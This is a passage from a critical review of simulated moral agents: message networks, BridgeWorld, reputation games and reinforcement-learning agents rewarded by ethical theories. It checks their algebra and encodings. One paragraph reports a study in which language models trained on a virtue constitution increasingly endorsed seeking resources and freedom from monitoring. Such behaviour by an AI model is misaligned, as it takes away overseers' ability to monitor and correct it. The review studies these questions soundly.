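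(−c + w × mu) / (1 + w) > w × mu, which rearranges to −c > w² × mu.

The right side is never negative, so an agent with a positive running cost would drop every message. The researchers report that transcended agents forward most of their messages, so the formula is almost certainly a misprint. Their published code would show whether it is.

The printed algorithms for the virtue, utilitarian and transcended agents also include a softmax step that has no effect on their decisions. The softmax function converts the scores for forwarding and dropping, u(f) and u(d), into probabilities, with the probability of forwarding equal to e^u(f) / (e^u(f) + e^u(d)). The agent then picks the option with the higher probability, which is always the one with the higher score.

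The scale of mu and mc would matter if the agents treated the result as an actual probability, as they appear to do in the 2022 model. A utilitarian would then drop about one message in 180 million with mu = 10 and mc = 1, but 13% of messages with mu = 1 and mc = 0.1, although the ratio of value to cost is the same. Anyone who rebuilds the testbed has to decide how agents use the result before comparing theories.

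### Uniform populations

Chhabra and colleagues first placed 100 agents of a single type on a random network. They sent 1,000 messages per round until the agents stopped adjusting, then measured the results in one more round of 1,000. Their main measure is a responsibility score, (f − d) / (f + d), where *f* is the number of messages an agent forwards and *d* here is the number it drops. An agent that forwards 80 messages out of 100 scores 0.6, and one that drops more than it forwards scores below zero.

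Among deontic agents, the score rose linearly with the forwarding probability they started with. The setup made this almost inevitable, because if every agent forwards with probability *q*, a share *q* of everyone's messages arrives and no agent has a reason to change. The score is then 2*q* − 1, a rescaling of the probability the programmer set.

For virtue agents, the score rose with the size of the bin and then levelled off. Transcended agents showed the same pattern as γ increased, but levelled off at a higher score. Utilitarian agents, which have no setting to vary, behaved much like transcended agents at the maximum γ. This also follows from the algebra, because when γ = 1 the weight *w* is 1 at any distance and the transcended rule becomes c < 2mu.

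The researchers also gave agents limited energy. An agent that uses more than a threshold amount "burns out" and stops forwarding for a fixed number of messages. When the threshold was raised, all four types of agent forwarded more, used more energy in total, and burned out less often. Scores varied most across the settings in deontic societies, where they sometimes fell below zero, and least in virtue societies.

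### Hostile agents and the conformity objection

In the next experiment, some agents were hostile and forwarded only 5% of messages. This affected deontic agents most. They forwarded fewer messages as the share of hostile agents grew, so their costs and burnouts fell. The other three types behaved almost as before, and virtue agents changed least.

The decline among deontic agents follows from the copying rule. Suppose a tenth of the agents are hostile and forward 5% of messages, while the rest forward 80%. On average, 72.5% of an agent's messages arrive (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05), so it lowers its own rate slightly. The other deontic agents do the same, which lowers the average in the next round, and their rates keep falling toward 5%. In a connected network, a single hostile agent would eventually bring all the others down to its own rate.

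How far the agents' rates fall depends on when the simulation stops. The printed algorithm counts an agent as settled if its latest change is below a threshold, but it doesn't take the absolute value of that change, so an agent whose rate is falling counts as settled immediately. If the program works the same way, the published figures may show a decline that was still under way when the simulation stopped.

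It is hard to see how the deontic agent relates to Kant. Chhabra and colleagues say that it follows his categorical imperative, the test of universal law. They argue that once a network has settled, each agent behaves as the whole network does, and so can be seen as following a universal maxim. But Kant asked what everyone could will as a law, not what an agent's neighbours happen to do. A network in which every agent drops every message is also settled, and Kant's test should rule that outcome out.

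The same researchers apply the test properly in the January 2023 version, in an example about health workers in the COVID-19 pandemic who could protect their families by staying at home. A deontic health worker considers what would happen if all of them stayed at home, sees that nobody would treat the sick, and goes to the hospital regardless of what colleagues are actually doing. An agent that reasoned this way in SPECTRA would imagine a network in which everyone drops messages, see that it would be useless, and forward the messages it receives.

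A Kantian might also defend a conditional principle, such as refusing to serve agents proven to drop messages, since the network would still work if everyone followed it. An agent following either principle would not lower its standards towards all its neighbours just because a few behave badly.

A few months earlier, in 2022, Deshmukh and Srinivasa had used almost the same copying rule as a baseline for their own model and called it reciprocity. About half of all messages got lost under it, as expected when the starting rates are random numbers between 0 and 1. "Conformity" would be the most accurate name, and Chhabra and colleagues themselves say in their discussion that deontic agents "conform" with their neighbourhood. The weakness of these agents against hostile ones is therefore good evidence against copying the neighbours but almost no evidence about deontology. With Kant's test in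 its simplest form, the deontic agents would have acted exactly like the utilitarians and moved from last place in forwarding to joint first.

The steadiness of the other types calls for similar caution. A utilitarian agent in SPECTRA cannot detect that its neighbours are hostile, so it cannot respond to that hostility.

### Four types in one network

For the mixed population, Chhabra and colleagues put 100 agents of each type into a network of 400. An agent with many links handles more traffic than one with few, so they ran 1,000 simulations with the types in random positions and averaged the results.

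Utilitarians forwarded the most messages and often burned out, but fewer of their own messages got through than any other group's. Deontic agents forwarded the fewest and seldom burned out. Virtue agents burned out most. Transcended agents, with γ set to 0.25, forwarded many messages and had the fewest burnouts. Their utility was "high" according to the later version of the study and "highest" according to the earlier one.

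The decision rules hardly allow other agents to exploit utilitarians. Deontic, virtue and utilitarian intermediaries ignore who sent a message. Transcended ones consider the sender, but they move closer to neighbours that deliver their messages, which should favour utilitarians. The only built-in handicap I can be sure of is that no agent relays its own messages, so a utilitarian has 99 utilitarians to rely on where the others have 100. This could account for at most one lost message in 399. Chhabra and colleagues don't explain the result, and until someone does, it is poor evidence that utilitarians are easy to exploit.

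The burnouts are easier to explain. Virtue and transcended agents include past costs in their decisions, so they become more reluctant to forward messages after a run of high-cost ones. The utilitarian agent considers only the current message. If it looked further ahead, it would count all the messages it could not forward while recovering, and would sometimes decline to forward one to avoid burning out. Adding the accumulated cost to the utilitarian rule would turn it into the transcended rule with γ = 1, so comparing the two rules would show how much of the difference comes from the missing term.

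The transcended agent accounts for its own costs and has a separate attitude to each neighbour, while the utilitarian agent lacks both features. Two of the study's four authors invented the better-equipped transcended agent. *Emergent Responsible Autonomy in Multi-Agent Systems* (Deshmukh, 2023), which summarises a doctoral thesis on the transcended model, cites SPECTRA as showing that the model adapts better than other ethical theories. Nothing suggests bad faith, but supporters of the rival theories should have encoded them.

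### Gains that exist only on paper

Computational transcendence is attractive because it makes cooperation rational even in a single encounter. Deshmukh and Srinivasa show this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 6, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. They assume that the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. For an agent at distance 1, cooperating is then worth 3 + 5γ/(1 + γ) and defecting is worth 0.5 + 5/(1 + γ). Cooperating is worth more when γ exceeds one third.

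However, part of the cooperator's gain is imaginary. A fully transcended agent that meets a defector receives nothing, but counts half of the defector's 10 as its own. The same problem arose in the message network when hostile agents took over the best-connected 20% of positions. Forwarding continued at nearly the usual rate, and the transcended agents distanced themselves from the hostile ones. But this barely hurt the hostile agents, which ended up with higher real payoffs than the cooperators. The cooperators came out ahead only when Deshmukh and Srinivasa added the "virtual" utility from other agents' success, which would be little help to a company whose delivery robots lost money to a competitor's.

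Agents could also adjust γ for themselves. Those that started low settled at around 0.6 on average, and nearly all messages got through. Deshmukh and Srinivasa conclude that the designer need not search for the best value. But each adjustment adds a positive amount, taken from an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. An agent's γ can therefore only rise, so the experiment could not have shown that caring less works better.

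More recent work tries to make the agents harder to exploit. *The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) adds trust, which an agent bases on its own experience and on the reputation of others, including agents it knows only through intermediaries. In simulations of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, identity and trust together could limit exploitation and sustain cooperation.

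### Supply chains and traffic lights

The group has also tried the transcended model in simulations of two practical problems. *Modeling Application Scenarios for Responsible Autonomy using Computational Transcendence* (Deshmukh, Adivi and Srinivasa, 2023) begins with a supply chain in which an intermediary collects orders from sellers and ships them to buyers. Shipping a batch is expensive for the intermediary. Waiting for more orders adds only a little book-keeping, but the delay hurts the sellers.

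A selfish intermediary ships only when its book-keeping costs exceed the cost of shipping. A "virtue" intermediary minimises the average delay per order, so it is quite unlike the virtue agent in SPECTRA and closer to a consequentialist with a narrow goal. The transcended intermediary weighs its own costs against the effect on the sellers. As γ rose, the average delay fell, while total utility and total cost both increased, so a manager could use γ to choose between cheap and prompt delivery.

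The traffic simulation is a grid of four intersections whose lights control which lane gets green. One type of light gives green to the lane where vehicles have waited longest, and another to the lane with the longest queue. The transcended light also accounts for traffic arriving from neighbouring intersections, and it adjusts its distance to each neighbour as the flow changes. Over multiple runs, the grid with transcended lights had the shortest average waiting time and the highest average speed.

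Neither competitor represents an ethical theory, and both ignore what the neighbouring intersections are sending. The transcended lights may have won simply because they had more information. A fairer competitor would use the same information to minimise total waiting time, without any notion of identity. Engineers have coordinated neighbouring traffic lights for decades. The paper cites the adaptive system developed for Sydney in the 1970s but leaves it out of the comparison.

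## Agents that learn virtues in a simulated commons

The virtue agent in the message network had one virtue and a fixed rule for exercising it. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022), Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, built agents with three virtues that grow or fade with experience. Stenseke placed them in BridgeWorld, a simulated tragedy of the commons, which is a social dilemma among many agents.

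### Food, bridges and drowning

BridgeWorld has five islands. Agents live on the central one, where nothing grows. Each day, which is one cycle of the program, they cross one of four bridges to look for food. Food grows on only one outer island at a time and moves to another every four days. An agent that picks the right island collects 1.25 units, and every agent eats one unit a day. An agent starves if it has less than one unit at mealtime. It also has a 10% chance of falling into the sea on each outward crossing.

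On the day the food moves, nobody knows where it is, so only about a quarter of the agents find it, by luck. Even if everyone went to the right island on the other three days, the average agent would collect about 4.06 units (3.25 × 1.25) and eat 4. With so little to spare, agents depend on each other for directions.

The agents face three moral choices. When another agent asks where the food is, an agent can tell the truth or lie. When someone calls for help from the water, it can attempt a rescue or ignore the call. When someone begs, it can hand over 1.25 units or refuse. Helping never brings the agent an immediate benefit, and rescuing and sharing each involve a loss.

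Honesty, courage and generosity determine these choices. Each virtue is a number from −1 (too little) to +1 (too much), with Aristotle's mean in between. Courage, for example, runs from cowardice to recklessness. In practice, only courage works as a mean. An agent with honesty above zero always tells the truth if it knows the answer, and one with generosity above zero gives to any beggar, even if the agent then goes hungry. For both virtues, a value of 0.1 has the same effect on these choices as 0.9. Stenseke admits that some virtues, such as honesty in BridgeWorld, may be "simply good".

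Each agent learns from a score for what it counts as flourishing, which Aristotle called *eudaimonia*. A selfish agent's score rises when it refuses to rescue or share and falls when it helps, while lying and telling the truth don't affect it. A praise-seeking agent's score rises when others praise it for honesty, rescues or gifts, and falls when they blame it. A third type combines selfish and selfless aims. After each choice, the program adjusts the virtue responsible for that choice by 0.1.

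### One rescue, step by step

Suppose a praise-seeker with courage 0.3 hears a call for help. The program draws a stream level between −1 (harmless) and +1 (deadly), say 0.2. The agent jumps in because its courage exceeds the stream level. The program then draws a second number from the same range, and the rescue succeeds if that number is also above the stream level. At a stream level of 0.2, this happens 40% of the time. If the second number is 0.5, both agents survive, the rescuer receives praise, and its courage rises to 0.4. The same rescue would lower a selfish agent's courage to 0.2. If the second number is below 0.2, both agents drown.

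The update rule, as Stenseke describes it in prose, does not quite work for courage. Success is supposed to move a virtue's value further from zero, so a positive value rises and a negative value falls. But an agent with courage −0.3 will still attempt a rescue in a stream of −0.6, and praise for succeeding would then make it more cowardly. The program presumably handles such cases differently, because praise-seekers did become reckless.

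Some arithmetic shows how much courage a society needs. At stream level *s*, a rescue fails with probability (1 + s)/2 and then kills two agents, so an attempt costs 1 + s lives on average. If nobody tries, one agent dies. Rescues therefore save lives only when *s* is below zero. If every agent has courage *c*, and somebody is always there to hear the call, the average number of deaths per fall is

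1 − (1 − c²)/4.

This is lowest, at 0.75, when c = 0. It is 1 at both extremes, so a society of heroes who always jump in loses as many members as a society of cowards who never do.

### Seven societies

Stenseke compared seven conditions, each with a uniform population of 100 agents run for 1,000 cycles and repeated ten times. In one condition, the agents learned nothing. In three others, they could both learn and copy a moral exemplar. The program paired each agent with another at random, and the agent copied all its partner's virtues if the partner had the same idea of flourishing and a higher score.

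| What the agents count as flourishing | Copy exemplars? | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Implied deaths per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | No | 2.452 | 0.508 | 12.3 |
| Selfish | No | 3.037 | 0.257 | 15.2 |
| Selfish | Yes | 4.076 | 0.913 | 20.4 |
| Praise | No | 2.218 | 0.042 | 11.1 |
| Praise | Yes | 2.286 | 0.075 | 11.4 |
| Selfish–selfless hybrid | No | 1.843 | 0.033 | 9.2 |
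| Selfish–selfless hybrid | Yes | 1.803 | 0.026 | 9.0 |

The last column is an inference. Stenseke divides the death rate by five in the graphs, and the reported means seem to be on the same scale. About ten of the 100 agents fall into the water each cycle, and selfish agents soon stop rescuing anyone, so a selfish society could hardly lose only three members per cycle, but fifteen is plausible. On this reading, the hybrid comes fairly close to the best possible result, because about 7.5 agents would drown per cycle even with ideal courage.

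Praise-seekers did little better than agents that learned nothing, and results for the no-learning society varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. Stenseke attributes the praise-seekers' poor results partly to praise, which encourages reckless rescues and excessive giving. Other agents praise a rescue and blame a refusal however strong the current is, so only death limits how courageous agents become. If all its members were fully courageous, a society would lose about ten of them per cycle to drowning, as many as the selfish society. Almost all the advantage of praise over selfishness would then come from fewer agents starving.

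Natural selection also helped the comparison group. The program replaces each dead agent, usually with a child that has the average virtues of two randomly chosen parents. The most self-sacrificing agents tend to die before they can become parents. By the end of one run, average courage had fallen to −0.45 and average generosity to −0.28, although no agent had learned anything.

Copying exemplars helped only the hybrid, and only slightly. According to Stenseke, it steadied the hybrid's virtues but made praise-seekers' virtues more volatile. The exemplar is whichever agent has the higher score. Among praise-seekers, that may be a reckless rescuer who has been lucky so far, so copying can improve a society only if the score rewards conduct that keeps its members alive.

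In selfish societies, copying raised the death rate by a third. This may be because agents that copy an exemplar also copy how honest it is, even though honesty doesn't affect a selfish agent's score. If the exemplar is a liar, lying can spread through the whole population, and nobody can get directions to the food. That would also help explain why the results varied so much between runs.

Stenseke predicts that self-interested freeloaders would exploit selfless agents in a mixed population, but the experiments did not include one. The hybrid's success is therefore weak evidence of how such agents would fare among selfish ones.

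### Fixed characters and changing reputations

In BridgeWorld, agents' characters change, but no agent remembers what anyone did. Hegde and colleagues instead gave each agent a fixed "level of ethics" between 0 and 1 and a changing reputation, which is the average opinion others have of it.

In 95% of interactions, two neighbours play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each chooses how far to cooperate, from 0 to 1. A player gains five times its partner's cooperation level and loses twice its own. Players cooperate more with partners their neighbours think well of. In the other 5% of interactions, one agent can give a neighbour 20 units or steal 20. An agent with an ethics level of 0.7 gives 70% of the time. News of the gift or theft reaches 80% of the population, who adjust their opinions.

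One experiment had 50 agents at each of five levels of ethics, from 0.1 to 0.9. The least ethical agents were the richest at first, because theft brought immediate gains and everyone started with the same neutral reputation. As reputations diverged, others cooperated less with the thieves, and the ethical agents overtook them. This took 165 rounds when a gift raised opinions of the giver by 0.006 and a theft lowered opinions of the thief by 0.008, but 54 rounds when the changes were 0.02 and 0.05. By round 1,500, wealth rose steeply with the level of ethics.

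The payoffs favour this outcome. In the interactions it starts, an agent that always steals gains 2 units more on average than one that always gives (5% of 40). An agent with the best reputation gains up to 4.75 units more than one with the worst (95% of 5). If chances to steal had been more common, or the thefts larger, the thieves might have stayed ahead.

How much an agent gained by being more ethical depended on whether society gave more weight to praise or to blame. Suppose a gift raises opinions by *a* and a theft lowers them by *b*. An agent's reputation then holds steady if its ethics level is b/(a + b), rises if the level is higher and falls if it is lower, ignoring the small changes from ordinary games. The break-even level is 0.75 if a theft counts three times as much as a gift, and 0.25 if a gift counts three times as much as a theft.

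The simulations fit this calculation. Where blame counted more, agents at the unethical end gained little from being somewhat more ethical. Where praise counted more, being slightly more ethical brought them much more wealth, while differences above an ethical level of about 0.4 hardly affected wealth. Hegde and colleagues suggest that rewarding good conduct may give people a stronger incentive to be ethical than punishing bad conduct. However, agents in their model cannot change their ethical level, so they are inferring the effect of reform from differences between agents. They also acknowledge the drawback that fairly ethical agents in a praise-heavy society could become a little less ethical without losing wealth.

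A few ethical agents also made the whole society richer. When 90 agents had a level of 0.1 or 0.2, total wealth rose steeply as the level of the other ten increased. Gifts and thefts only move wealth around, so the increase must have come from greater cooperation in the ordinary games.

### Temperance as an inner conflict

Stenseke and Hegde's group both represent a virtue as a single number. Lasquety-Reyes (2019), in *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics*, accepts this as a simple method but objects that it leaves out the struggle between reason and desire. To include that struggle, Lasquety-Reyes built a model of temperance, or moderation in physical pleasures, on a simplified version of Sugarscape.

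Food comes in portions of one, two or three units. One unit is healthy and two are healthier, but three make the agent ill. By custom, nobody may eat more than one unit, and any agent that sees another eat more punishes it. An agent decides whether to eat by adding up four scores, for hunger, desire, what it has learned and social pressure, and it eats if the total is above zero.

In one worked example, a hungry agent has eaten three units of food once, fallen ill and been punished. Its scores are 3 for hunger, 2 for desire, −2 for learning and −1 for social pressure. They total 2, so it eats three units again. After a second illness and punishment, the scores are 3, 1, −4 and −2, which total −2, and it leaves the food alone.

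The published results describe individual agents in small simulations. On a crowded five-by-five grid with five agents, one agent gave up three-unit portions after two tries and two-unit portions after three tries. On a larger grid, another agent had eaten two units several times before any other agent saw it do so. By the time others began to punish it, the habit was strong enough to persist. Lasquety-Reyes compares this to the importance of upbringing and leaves open whether the agent is virtuous. It is hard to see why obeying a custom that makes everyone less healthy should count as temperance.

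### Consequentialism in disguise?

A virtue in BridgeWorld grows when the action it produced raises the agent's score, so learning depends entirely on results. Stenseke anticipates the objection that this is just consequentialism with learning, and replies that outcomes guide the training but the agent's character produces the action. When a call for help comes, the agent compares its courage with the stream level and does not calculate consequences. Critics could also say the model is really deontology, since "rescue if courage exceeds the stream level" is a rule. Stenseke answers that the traits are meant to produce behaviour that suits the context where such rules do not apply. Stenseke does not claim that virtue ethics is superior, and would prefer a hybrid of all three theories.

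The first reply is correct about the moment of decision, but it implies that almost any program that learns habits from rewards follows virtue ethics. Consequentialists can also recommend habits that have good results. A praise-seeker also has the wrong motive. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, explain that for Aristotle a virtue leads a person to act rightly "for the right reasons", and a rescuer who only wants applause does not meet that standard.

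A more practical test is to change the rewards. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) treats virtues as stable habits that persist when incentives, partners or surroundings change. BridgeWorld's agents would probably fail this test. If their neighbours began to praise cowards and blame rescuers, an agent's courage score would fall by 0.1 per lesson, going from +1 to −1 in 20 lessons.

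Ghasemi and Crowley criticise the usual alternatives as well. Designers have to write rules in advance, and the rules break down in ambiguous or changing situations. A single reward squeezes different values into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and invites agents to raise the number without doing what the designer wanted. They propose four remedies:

- Agents would pick up good habits by watching others, including imperfect models.
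- Each value would have its own reward, so that a gain in efficiency could not silently cancel a loss in fairness.
- Training would penalise agents for straying from a template of virtuous behaviour.
- Researchers would draw on other traditions, such as the Daoist ideal of minimal intervention.

Only the template method has a reported experimental result. Vishwanath and colleagues had suggested training agents in role-playing games such as *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who can take bribes to support a family. Ghasemi and Crowley describe an experiment inspired by that game, in which the agent maximised R − λL. R is the ordinary reward, L measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the template, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. The agent chose the honest action more often as λ increased. But the experiment had only one agent, and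 someone had to write the template first.

Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether all ethical guidance in this kind of learning ends up as a single number. With this formula it does, because the agent subtracts the penalty from the reward and maximises what is left. Ghasemi and Crowley's own design tries to avoid this by using a filter to block forbidden actions, then a "context router" to pass the decision to either a virtue-based or a utilitarian program. They hope the router can learn when to use each program by interacting with other agents, but they have not tested it. The router's designer would still have to decide what counts as a good choice between the theories.

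### Virtues written in words

An older objection was that nobody could program virtues. *Evolving Ethics*, by researchers at Monash, argues in a passage Lasquety-Reyes quotes that virtues depend on the exact meaning of words, so simulating them properly would require a machine that understands language. Lasquety-Reyes disagreed, because probabilities and simple learning rules already capture part of what a virtue is. Designers can now also describe the virtues to a language model in plain words.

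In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained each model on one of three "constitutions", sets of written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise answers, which then serve as training material. One constitution was based on Aristotle's virtues, one demanded subordination to humans, and one was a general constitution about being helpful and harmless. The models trained on virtues did especially well at refusing to help with weapons, crime and misinformation. But with more training, they increasingly endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking resources or freedom from monitoring. The models trained to be subordinate showed the least of this behaviour but were the easiest to misuse.

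The encoding matters here too. The virtue constitution calls for autonomy and a sense of self-worth as well as honesty and justice, so one would expect some resistance to control. A constitution that put more emphasis on humility might produce a different result.

### From simple robots to cars and companions

Stenseke doubts that BridgeWorld resembles the moral situations people face. Each kind of request calls for exactly one virtue, so the agents never have to choose between, say, honesty and kindness. A machine outside the simulation would first have to recognise which virtue a situation calls for, and then whether its action had turned out well. Only the experimenter can see the death rate, and it does not measure equality, freedom or respect. Events in BridgeWorld also happen one at a time, and learning methods that work well in such settings often work badly in physical ones. Larger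 neural networks would make a machine's reasons harder to inspect.

Stenseke therefore suggests applying virtue-based systems in stages. In the short term, they could sort moral data, select actions and control movement in simple robots, and take part in further simulations. In the medium term, they might balance competing priorities in self-driving vehicles or help social robots become more sensitive to people. People might accept them as members of a moral community only in the long term. This order is cautious, but BridgeWorld provides no evidence that success at one stage would prepare a system for the next. The simulation leaves out the kind of conflict a car faces when it has to weigh its passengers' safety against a cyclist's.

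By the time of the doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) had become more sceptical about starting from a theory at all. Even if a community agreed completely on a theory, its machine could fail to reflect it, because every step of the encoding, down to fitting the algorithm to its setting, leaves room for interpretation. Stenseke had learned from working on BridgeWorld that small technical details can decide whether a system works. Stenseke had also planned a benchmark for comparing moral machines, but came to think that it could not compare machines built for different environments. In the thesis, Stenseke recommends starting from the human practice in which a robot will work instead of from a theory.

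## Learning agents rewarded for acting morally

Stenseke's agents adjusted their virtues by a fixed step after each choice. Most learning agents use a more general method, reinforcement learning, which is the trial-and-error learning from rewards mentioned earlier. The agent gradually settles on a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that brings the most reward over time. A common version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and corrects it after every step:

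new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here R is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and γ discounts future rewards. A designer who wants a moral agent can write a moral theory into R and let the agent learn how to behave.

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed several dozen such projects in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. Changing the reward was the most common approach. Researchers generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethics, so the projects provide little evidence about how the theories compare with each other. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, of University College London and the University of Bologna, are an exception.

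### Moral theories as rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) defines one selfish agent and five moral ones. In the table, M is the agent's own payoff in a round and O is the other player's.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | M |
| Utilitarian | M + O |
| Deontological | −ξ for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
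| Virtue: equality | 1 − (gap between M and O) / (M + O) |
| Virtue: kindness | ξ for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue: mixed | β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with kindness rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |

Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5, close to the largest payoff in their games, and β to 0.5. Their labels "virtue" and "duty" are debatable. They call kindness a virtue because it is supposed to come from within the agent, whereas the duty comes from society. But the program doesn't represent that difference, and "always cooperate" could equally be a duty.

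Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Four of the agents would receive these rewards:

| Agent's move, other's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
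| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The selfish agent does best by defecting, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma. The utilitarian gets 6 instead of 4 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 4 instead of 2 by cooperating with a defector, so cooperation is its best reply to either move. But if a successful defector got 7 points instead of 4, exploiting a cooperator would produce a total of 7, against 6 for mutual cooperation, and the utilitarian would learn to exploit cooperators. The equality agent does best by matching the other's move, and it values mutual defection as highly as mutual cooperation.

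The deontological agent receives a reward of −5 if it defects against a player who cooperated last time, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always cooperates and one that plays TIT FOR TAT would therefore both avoid the penalty, although only the first is easy to exploit.

### Pairs of agents in three games

Tennant and colleagues paired every type of agent with every type, including itself, for 10,000 rounds, and repeated each pairing 100 times. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs and two other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, each player would rather leave the work to the other, but both do worst if neither does it. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who doubts the other may hunt a hare instead. "Steady cooperators" in the table are the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents, which by the end of training never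 defected against any opponent.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs if both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Payoffs to a lone defector and its partner | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Payoffs if both defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Selfish agent exploits a steady cooperator | 100% of runs | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Selfish agent and steady cooperator both cooperate | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
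| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

The percentages in the middle rows probably reflect slow learning more than morality, so they are weak evidence that a kinder game makes a selfish agent kinder. Against a steady cooperator, a selfish agent should always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma and always cooperate in the Stag Hunt, because in each case that move earns 5 points and the other earns 4. Yet in both games it chose the less profitable move in roughly two runs out of five. A likely explanation is that all agents begin by moving at random. Against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 3 points in these two games, so a selfish agent learns nothing from the early rounds about which move is better, and random moves become rarer as training goes on.

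The steady cooperators also did equally well on total payoff, equality and the payoff of the worse-off player. The choice of games made this likely, because in all three the total is highest when both players cooperate, and even a lone cooperator raises it. Maximising the total and always being kind therefore require the same behaviour. A game in which they require different behaviour would have been a better test of the theories.

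The deontological agent is vulnerable because of how the program breaks ties between actions. All Q-values start at zero, and this agent always earns zero for cooperating, so its estimate for cooperation never changes. Its estimate for defecting against a player that has just defected never changes either, so the two options stay tied against a selfish opponent. Since the agent was exploited in every run, the program must have broken the tie in favour of cooperation. If it had favoured defection, the same duty would have produced TIT FOR TAT, and the selfish agent could not have kept exploiting it.

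In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent defended itself against the selfish agent, and the two always ended in mutual defection. But it also exploited steady cooperators in 15–20% of runs, and it produced less equality than the agents that were not rewarded for equality. Tennant and colleagues attributed this to incomplete learning, because the agent slowly became fully cooperative when they trained it for longer.

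Adding equality to kindness did not protect the mixed agent from defectors, because cooperating still earned it more reward. Against a defector in this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating scores 0.4 for equality and 1 for kindness, while defecting scores 1 for equality and 0 for kindness. When β, the weight on equality, is 0.5, cooperating earns 0.7 in total and defecting earns 0.5. Defecting becomes the better reply only when β exceeds 0.625, which fits the finding that the mixed agent became defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

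### When agents choose their partners

In the paired experiments, agents could not leave a partner who exploited them. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) lets agents choose whom to play. It also adds four antisocial types whose rewards reverse the moral ones, such as an "anti-utilitarian" that tries to minimise the total payoff and an aggressive agent that earns a reward for every defection. Together with the selfish agent and four of the earlier moral types, there were nine types. Each mixed population had 16 members, with eight of one type and one of each of the others.

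In every episode, each agent looked at everyone's last move, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the worked example. It learned with two neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing. The researchers ran each population for 30,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs.

About 70% of agents cooperated by the end when utilitarians or kind agents were the majority. The kind majority reached this level less smoothly, dipping to about 60% around episode 9,000, when defecting still helped agents get chosen. With a deontological majority, cooperation settled at 60%, although the deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. They preferred to play with the anti-utilitarian and the aggressive agent, which repeatedly defected against them. Deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, and the two antisocial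 agents did especially well among them.

As Tennant and colleagues explain, a deontological agent loses reward only by defecting against a cooperator, so the safest partner is a defector. To keep agents exploring, the program made 5% of their moves random, and half of those were defections. Once a deontological agent had learned to cooperate, these random defections were its only remaining violations. They lowered its reward by an average of 0.125 points per game with a partner that had just cooperated (a 2.5% chance of a 5-point penalty), but had no effect with one that had just defected. Game payoffs did not count in its reward, so this small difference was enough to make it choose exploiters as partners.

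An agent trained with a duty encoded as a penalty learns to minimise the penalty, and this one did so by avoiding everyone it had a duty to. If the designer had instead removed the option of betraying a cooperator, as in Bench-Capon's simplest deontological agent, no partner would have been riskier than another. As with the copying rule in the message network, the result is stronger evidence against the encoding than against duty ethics.

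The single selfish agent cooperated most among equality agents, where it learned to do so nearly 40% of the time. Among utilitarians, its cooperation had fallen to 10% by the second half of training. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it was responding to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40% of the time. This may be because equality agents are rewarded most for matching their partner, so a selfish agent that cooperates with them can get cooperation in return later. Utilitarians cooperate regardless, which gives a selfish partner no reason to do the same.

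Despite this influence, the equality majority cooperated less overall than the utilitarian, kind or deontological majorities, and it reached equality as much through mutual defection as through mutual cooperation. Designers would get more cooperation from a population of kind agents, even with one selfish agent exploiting them, but might prefer equality agents if they expected many selfish newcomers. The experiment doesn't show whether equality agents would be the better choice then, because no population combined several selfish agents with an equality majority.

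### A language model trained on moral rewards

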